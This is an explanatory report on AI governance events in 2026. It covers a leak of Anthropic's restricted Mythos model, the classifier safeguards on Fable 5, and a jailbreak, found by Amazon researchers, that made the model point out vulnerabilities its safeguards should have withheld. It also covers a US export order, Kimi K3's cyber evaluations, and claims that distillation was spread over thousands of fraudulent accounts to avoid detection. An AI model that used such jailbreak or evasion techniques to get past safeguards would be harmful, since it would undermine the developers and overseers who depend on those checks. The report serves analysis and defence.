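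The host also has to notice the leak. Anthropic can contact the holder of an approved organisation's account. When requests come through a transfer station, though, Anthropic sees the station and not the customer, and one account may serve dozens of people. Anthropic can stop any particular leak of this kind but has not managed to shut down the market in such access.

### Whether the leak discredited the programme

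The security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He also argued that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* criticised Anthropic for relying on vendors' environments instead of technical controls.

Others doubted that there was much to protect. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) called the model "Supposedly-Super-Dangerous", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's warnings as "fear-based marketing". Altman is a competitor, but Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for building the most powerful model. The leak has little bearing on this dispute, because the unauthorised users made websites with the model, which doesn't show how well it writes exploits. The outside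 tests are better evidence, and they support Anthropic's claims about the size of the advance, though not every frightening headline.

The complaint about security is more serious because Anthropic had called the model too dangerous for general use, yet could not restrict it to its chosen users for even one day. Vetting users did not keep the model entirely out of other hands.

But Glasswing could work without keeping out every unauthorised user. General release would have given the model to anyone willing to pay, including criminals who already had targets in mind and needed only a better tool. A handful of curious people with a contact at a contractor are a much smaller danger, and Anthropic could cut off their access. Later evidence is consistent with this view. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable abuse that the company stopped between December 2025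 and August 2026. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved Mythos or Fable models. However, the report includes only cases that Anthropic caught and chose to publish.

This defence is weaker against intelligence agencies, because a spy with the same contractor's access would not have built websites or talked to Bloomberg. Lindner offered no evidence that China had used the model, but the leak showed that one person at an outside firm was enough to get in. Glasswing probably kept Mythos Preview from ordinary criminals much better than from states, though states had less to gain from it because they already have skilled hackers.

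When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it required new partners to meet its security standards before they got access. It did not link this requirement to the leak, though the leak had shown why it was needed. Stricter standards help, but the 150 new organisations also brought in many more people who might share an account.

Open-source maintainers were also receiving reports of serious flaws faster than they could patch them, a weakness in the programme that better security would not have fixed. Fortune (2026) argued that the breach drew attention to a bigger problem, that AI can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can respond.

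## Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026: an export order on access to a hosted model

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it did not yet have the safeguards to release such a model safely to the public. On 9 June it decided that its new safeguards were good enough and released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for members of Project Glasswing. Three days later the US government ordered the company to keep both from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

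### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 comes with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. If a request concerns cyber security, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt at distillation, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had no such restriction on cyber security work, which Glasswing's members needed it for.

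Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block too much rather than too little. They stop clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, but also many that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these extra refusals a "safety margin". Someone who tricks the classifiers may get past only these extra refusals, and so obtain only help that other models give freely. A *universal* jailbreak is much worse because it unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities.

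Testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic warned that no model was likely to be completely resistant. Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to catch attacks the classifiers missed. A person close to the company, cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said the government had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

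### Eighteen days in June

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive reportedly warns officials about a jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
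| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers found that when they asked Fable 5 to read code and fix the flaws, it would point out vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have withheld. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported this to senior officials. The administration then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow.

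David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull Fable 5 and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Outsiders have only the participants' accounts of those calls.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. He told the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

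The order left Americans at home free to use both models. They lost access anyway, for practical reasons:

1. A "foreign person" meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French student on an exchange in Boston counted as much as one in Paris.
2. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking users outside the United States.
3. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It had begun asking some users for photo ID in April, but a driving licence, for example, doesn't usually show citizenship.
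4. Many requests reached the models through other companies' software. One account could serve thousands of employees, and Anthropic had no list of who they were.
5. The order took effect at once, which left no time to build a system of checks.

Within hours, Anthropic disabled a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed available. Customers who wanted to keep using a controlled model would also have had to separate foreign employees from the rest of their staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, warned that automated tools could pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model without the employee logging in to it.

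The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) wrote in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that such a rule locks most engineers at American labs out of their own best models. They relied on figures for foreign-born staff, who make up as much as 70% of staff at leading labs, but many of them are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not affect.

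Some early users kept access to Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. According to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, only Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos officially confirmed this, and Anthropic declined to comment. Nobody has explained why the EU's cyber security agency lost access. The agency may have already switched to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered existing users as an upgrade, or Anthropic may have treated a foreign public body more cautiously than the order required.

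On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained under the export controls. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, but Commerce could inspect the list of organisations using it. Nobody could inspect Fable 5's users, so preventing misuse by them depended entirely on the disputed safeguards. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

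### The dispute over the danger

Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House was also motivated by a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed source, who did not make clear which group it was or how it had gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the order.

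Days before the order, the White House asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, a South Korean carrier that had just joined Glasswing, because of its alleged Chinese ties. Anthropic complied at once. SK Telecom denies the ties. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's* treats this as separate from the dispute over Fable 5.

Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak gave nobody anything new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In Anthropic's more thorough tests over the next two weeks, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of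 them, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Every model the company tried could do that too, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing dangerous out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have got by developing the same trick. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability. Anthropic did not dispute the model's ability, and called Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The two sides disagreed about whether the gap in the safeguards gave access to those abilities or only to the safety margin. Anthropic said it was only the margin, and Lutnick's letter contained no example of anything worse.

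In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong, though this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, made after the dispute ended.

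About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, as Anthropic also demanded. They argued, contrary to Anthropic's advertising, that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but not uniquely so.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

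Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* lists the three commitments named in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

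In its own account, Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government.

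Relations had improved by September, when Lutnick said that the administration trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he told an interviewer, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government before release, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

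Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic objected to how the government had used such a power, without a public standard or clear evidence. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, but asked what standard it had applied and how a company could appeal.

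### Whether using a model is an export

American export law was written for things that cross borders, and the Commerce Department had to interpret it broadly to cover a chatbot. An *export* normally means sending or taking an item out of the country. The Export Administration Regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Commerce can require a licence to export any of these.

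A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Under this rule, an export order could apply to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

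Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. The department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect without public consultation, and Kessler said that, unlike licence applications, they do not need sign-off from other departments.

The letter's legal grounds fitted the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the regulations the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. The order covered foreigners from every country, and Lutnick did not say what military use he had in mind. He also relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

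Even with a valid ground for control, Commerce still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein considers three candidates. The first, the model weights, is the easiest to defend because the weights are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on the weights alone would have applied only to foreign employees who handle them. The second is particular answers, such as instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. Treating these as technology might justify a control on those answers, but the letter named the models, not any kind of output.

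In practice, the order restricted access itself. Export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already did so. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology under the regulations, and that Commerce has said potential access is not a release. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

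Commerce's best answer is that distillation lets foreign users extract some of the technology through access alone. Against this, the *Harvard Law Review* essay draws an analogy to ordinary software. Computers run object code, which is mostly unreadable to people, unlike the source code that programmers write. With enough patience, someone can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover object code.

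The analogy helps Anthropic but is imperfect, because distillation is already a business practice, used in campaigns against Anthropic's own models, and a student model trained on millions of answers may be valuable. Still, a general worry that some users might distil a model is a weak reason to treat every foreigner's question as an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

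### The exemption for published information

Export rules normally don't cover information or software that is already public. This is partly because a licence can't keep foreigners from reading what is in every library, and partly because the constitutional protection of free speech makes American officials wary of licensing publication. Under this exemption, a developer can post a model's weights publicly but may need permission to send the same file privately to a foreign customer.

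The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic could have tried to use the exemption too, because Fable 5 was so widely available. This would have put Commerce in an awkward position. If answering a question counts as releasing the model, Anthropic had already released it to almost anyone who signed up. If it doesn't, there was no export. But Anthropic had kept the weights secret and excluded some countries, so a court might well have decided that offering a popular service did not amount to publishing the model.

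The government had tried once before to control model weights, in the AI diffusion rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025. The rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half that number, to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models at the time.

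The Commerce Department exempted published weights however much computing had gone into them, writing that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, reasoning that nobody would have a reason to steal it. Users could train a published model further without creating a controlled one, provided the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10% of the original training, whichever was higher.

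The exemption for weaker closed models would have widened with each stronger open-weight release and not narrowed again, as can happen with tests of marginal risk. A single such release from China could have freed closed American models from control.

The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, saying that it stifled American innovation. When officials wanted to control Fable 5 a year later, they had no standing rule for model weights, so they used a letter to one company. The diffusion rule would not have helped them much, because it controlled copies of the weights, which Fable 5's users did not have.

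### A switch that works only on hosted models

The June order worked as a means of control, though crudely. Commerce could shut down one of the world's most capable models worldwide within hours, without a court order or any foreign government's help. That speed would have been valuable if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed. Commerce could also restore the model once it was satisfied, so if the shutdown was a mistake, users lost only eighteen days of access to one model.

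Foreign users saw the same power as a risk. Nolan quotes the British MP Al Carns, who said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can shut off infrastructure they control. Open-weight models protect against this, because a hospital with its own copy doesn't depend on Washington or Anthropic for access.

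Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the market's reply and say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, so the order could at most have influenced the release date and the advertising. The move towards Chinese models also began before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models had already grown from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. But the unexplained shutdown gave customers another reason to switch, as the senators also warned.

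*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models at certain chokepoints, even though developers lose control once they publish. A government can, for example, restrict the chips people need to run large models, or forbid companies in its territory to host a particular one. Such measures make a model harder to use, but they can't do to GLM-5.2 what Lutnick's letter did to Fable 5 in one evening, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever Z.ai or any government decides.

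## Kimi K3, July 2026: near-frontier weights published for download

On 16 July 2026, fifteen days after Fable 5 returned, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on its website, apps and API. For eleven days K3 was available only as a hosted model, which Moonshot could change or withdraw. On 27 July the company published the weights, as promised at launch. Customers who disliked depending on Anthropic or the US government could now download a serious alternative. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this good until early 2027.

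K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, but it doesn't use them all at once. Most of its layers contain 896 blocks of parameters called *experts*, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. *Kimi K3*, the model card Moonshot AI published with the weights, gives the number of active parameters as 104 billion.

The licence is stricter than the one for K3's predecessor, K2, which only required large businesses to display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a new clause for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The clause protects Moonshot's income from hosting but doesn't stop anyone from downloading the weights.

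OpenAI had tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss before publishing it. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists dozens of benchmark scores but no test of how much a modified K3 could help an attacker. Two governments tested the unmodified model's hacking abilities in the days before the weights came out.

### K3 beside Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The gap was small on most of the tests in K3's model card, and K3 was ahead on some.

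| Test | Kind of task | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| CritPt | Research problems in physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard expert questions | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 |
| FrontierSWE | Difficult software projects | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | Long software projects | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
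| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a desktop computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

K3 beat Fable 5 on three of the card's nine coding tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven. Fable 5's safeguards complicate the comparison, because its classifiers send some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. This happened in 35% of SWE-Marathon tasks, and Moonshot acknowledges that it may have lowered Fable 5's score. K3's seven-point lead on that test could be due as much to the safeguards as to K3's ability. This may not matter to customers, since the public can only buy Fable 5 with its safeguards on. But a comparison with Fable 5 without safeguards would better show how far Moonshot had caught up with Anthropic, and Moonshot had no way to run one.

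Outside rankings roughly match Moonshot's own assessment. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 points on its general index, against 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites.

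The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more reserved. In *On Kimi K3*, he pointed out that K3's scores came from running it at maximum effort, which usually meant it produced far more text than its rivals on similar tests. He expected it to do less well in practice. Moonshot partly agreed, acknowledging "a noticeable gap in user experience".

### The joint cyber evaluation

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it could write exploits, an ability that general benchmarks hardly measure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, therefore tested K3's hacking ability while it was still a hosted model. They published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

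*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only two tests, because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited what the institutes could run. In the first, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and tries to exploit it in stages. The early stages include reaching the faulty code and making it crash, and later ones include reading and changing memory. In the final stage, the model runs code of its own choosing, which lets an attacker take over the target.

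K3 scored 32% across 41 flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber work a month earlier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives 76% for the leading American models. K3 never reached the top rung, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has up to 100 million tokens to finish. The AI Security Institute had run Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 through the same simulation in April, so the results can be compared directly.

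| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |

K3 did not match Mythos Preview. The number of completions is weak evidence, since a model with a 30% success rate would complete at most one of ten attempts about 15% of the time. The average number of steps is better evidence, and it puts K3 barely ahead of Opus 4.6. ExploitBench also suggests that K3 was weaker than Mythos Preview, though UK AISI and CAISI don't name the American models they compared with K3. K3 never managed to turn a flaw into a working attack, which was the ability that had set Mythos Preview apart from Opus 4.6.

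The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any task in Irregular's suite of multi-stage attack scenarios, but it solved nothing in a harder suite that requires new research on real targets. Irregular thought K3 lacked reliability over long operations more than it lacked basic security knowledge.

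These results are still worrying. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint evaluation. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. An ordinary criminal who asks Fable 5 for an exploit gets a refusal or an answer from Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's advantage over K3 for that person is smaller than the scores suggest. K3 also completed the full simulated attack in one in ten attempts, which shows that it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network on its own once somebody has given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is weak evidence of what K3 could do against well-protected companies.

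The institutes also tested K3 as Moonshot had made it, but since 27 July anyone with enough hardware has been able to train it further. The software for doing so was ready the same day. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), written by developers who had worked with Moonshot and the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a 12-hour training run that raised K3's score on a mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. Further training may improve hacking ability less. OpenAI gained little when it trained gpt-oss on security puzzles, but K3 is a far stronger starting model, and nobody has published a comparable attempt with it.

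### The allegation that Moonshot distilled Fable

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote on X that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (Acharya and Chiacu, 2026, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*). CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* reports that he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for this, which could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Kratsios did not explain how the government got this information. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before the article appeared.

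Other senior officials repeated the charge. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration tried to distinguish covert distillation from open models in general, which it still supported. On the day the weights came out, China's Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), dismissing the accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" and adding that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Even if the second claim is true, it doesn't help to show that Moonshot is innocent.

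In large-scale distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a teacher model and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones, such as code that fails its tests, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts. The student learns ways of working through problems as well as facts, so the most useful answers show the steps. Stanford's Alpaca needed only 52,000 examples to imitate the manner of a chatbot. Teaching a model to handle long programming tasks takes many more, and no provider would sell that many to one unknown customer without asking questions.

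Developers that want to hide what they are doing therefore spread their requests over many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Brussels Times' *White House accuses China of clandestinely copying US AI*. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, which leaves only about 3 million for Moonshot and DeepSeek combined. It later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks.

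Those numbers help explain why distillation is hard for a host to catch. Alibaba's alleged campaign comes to about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 27 a day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send, so a limit on each account's use would catch very little of it. The host has to notice that thousands of accounts behave alike, and resellers' shared accounts make that pattern even harder to see. Fable 5's classifiers instead examine the requests themselves and send suspected distillation to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A developer that set off those classifiers would have collected Opus 4.8's answers instead of Fable 5's.

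The dates limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. The public could use Fable 5 for three days in June and then for another fifteen days before K3's launch. Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months, so Moonshot must have done most of the work before Fable 5 was released to the public. But developers typically teach a model to follow instructions and handle long tasks near the end of training, and fifteen days would be enough to affect that stage. At the rate of Alibaba's alleged campaign, Moonshot could have gathered about 10 million exchanges in that time.

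The notes to Moonshot's benchmark scores show that Moonshot, or a third party working for it, had run Fable 5 through several long sets of tasks by the launch, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Developers routinely test their rivals' models, and these tests don't show that Moonshot trained on Fable 5's answers. But if anything stopped Moonshot from doing so, it can't have been Anthropic's geographic block.

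Distillation can pass on a model's behaviour through its answers, but it can't account for K3's unusual internal design, which no number of answers would have revealed. LMSYS had to rewrite much of its software because K3 broke many of the usual assumptions. Moonshot says the new design, together with better data and training methods, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, concluded in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation from American models had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled". Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Bloomberg it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on the company's models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* mentions that K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, sometimes called itself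 Claude. That is some evidence of distillation, but people post so many of Claude's answers online that a model could pick up the name from ordinary web pages.

K3's weakness at exploits might be another sign of distillation, as The Decoder suggested. This makes sense because a model trained on Fable 5's outputs can't learn what Fable 5's classifiers block. But a model developed without using Fable 5 might well fall short on the same tasks, because they are the hardest.

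Publishing the weights did not settle the question. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that an open-weight release need not disclose the training data or the model's development history. Moonshot could do the most to answer the charge by letting an independent examiner inspect its training data, and the White House could publish what it knows. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably learned something from Claude models over the year and may have used Fable late in K3's training, but the claim that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable is hard to reconcile with the dates.

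If Moonshot relied heavily on Claude, Anthropic could delay the next model like K3 by improving its detection, but no restriction on Claude accounts would make much difference if Moonshot relied mostly on its own research.

### Who can run a model this size

The download is 1.56 terabytes, and running K3 at a reasonable speed requires holding all of it in the fast memory attached to AI chips. Only 104 billion parameters are active for each token, which reduces the computation needed. It doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the model uses different experts for each token and all of them have to be loaded.

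Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3's 1,560 gigabytes of weights takes at least 12 of them, plus room for the text the model is processing. The user report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a successful installation on 16, which leaves about 700 gigabytes beyond the weights. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so six could hold the weights, and a standard server contains eight.

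Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 closely linked chips. That advice is for companies serving many customers, which can use the hardware much more efficiently at that scale. MarketWatch puts the price of suitable racks at $4 million to $6 million each. A university department or a criminal gang that wanted K3 only for itself could rent 16 chips instead. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, that would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day.

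Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a good laptop. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, less than a hundredth of K3's size. A model this small isn't expected to rival K3 in general, but it is good enough for some jobs. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested how well models do the work of a security analyst who writes rules for detecting attacks. In the first step, finding relevant reports about a threat and explaining why they matter, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.93 and K3 scored 0.86. The difference may not mean much, because other AI models did the grading and this was only one step of the job.

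Most people who want to use K3 will never need to own or rent the chips. According to Willison, seven companies were already selling access to it through OpenRouter when the weights came out. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot charges 30 cents per million for input tokens that its servers have recently processed, which lowers the price of long tasks because the model processes the same material repeatedly.

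At Moonshot's prices, one 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack would cost about $72 if 89 million of the tokens were repeated input ($26.70), 10 million were new input ($30) and 1 million were output ($15). The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the same amount of use cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. An attacker who had to rent 16 H200s would pay that much in under two hours.

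Because using a hosted copy is so much easier than running one, hosting companies can restore some of the control that Moonshot gave up. They can see requests, close accounts and comply with court or government orders. Moonshot also has leverage over the larger hosts because its licence requires them to sign an agreement, though it seems to want the money rather than a say in who their customers are. But each host sets its own policy for K3, whereas a single developer decides on Fable 5's safeguards. Someone refused by one host can try another, possibly in another country, and a well-funded group that expects every host to refuse it can rent machines and run its own copy. Controls on hosting would therefore deter casual misuse of K3 far better than they would deter a serious attack.

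### How many months open models trail

The usual way to measure the lag between open and closed models is to test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between their releases. Shortly before K3's weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute published an estimate of 4 to 7 months for cyber security, based on two sets of tests. On 70 short tasks, with levels ranging from a technically minded beginner to a specialist with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the network simulation, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

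Applying the same method to K3 gives several answers, depending on what counts as catching up.

| Measure | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress in the network simulation | 17 steps | 16 steps, Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 5 months |
| First full completion of the simulation | 1 attempt in 10 | 3 in 10, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 3 months |
| First solved task in Irregular's attack scenarios | Solved | Solved in early 2026 | About 4 to 6 months |
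| Taking over V8 in ExploitBench | 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41 for the strongest models | Not caught up |

The second row is the most favorable to K3 because it equates a single success with fairly regular success. Its count also starts on the day Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, a useful date for defenders because the partners began repairing software then.

Estimates of the lag in general ability are similar. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months, using data from outside the institute. Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six. He added that the months were "denser now", meaning that closed models improve more in six months than they used to. The gap in ability can therefore stay the same or widen even if the lag gets shorter.

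The method also understates what an open-weight model can do if evaluators don't tune their tools for it, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks its own tests probably did so slightly. A past lag is a poor guide to the next one. The institute warned that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a big jump in hacking ability, and that this didn't show how long it would take to copy the jump itself.

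Three months after the jump in capability, K3 had some of Mythos Preview's skill at moving through a network but none of its ability to finish an exploit in V8, so Anthropic's restrictions were still useful in July. They would have been much less useful for a model whose main danger was in general coding or research, where K3 was already a fair substitute.

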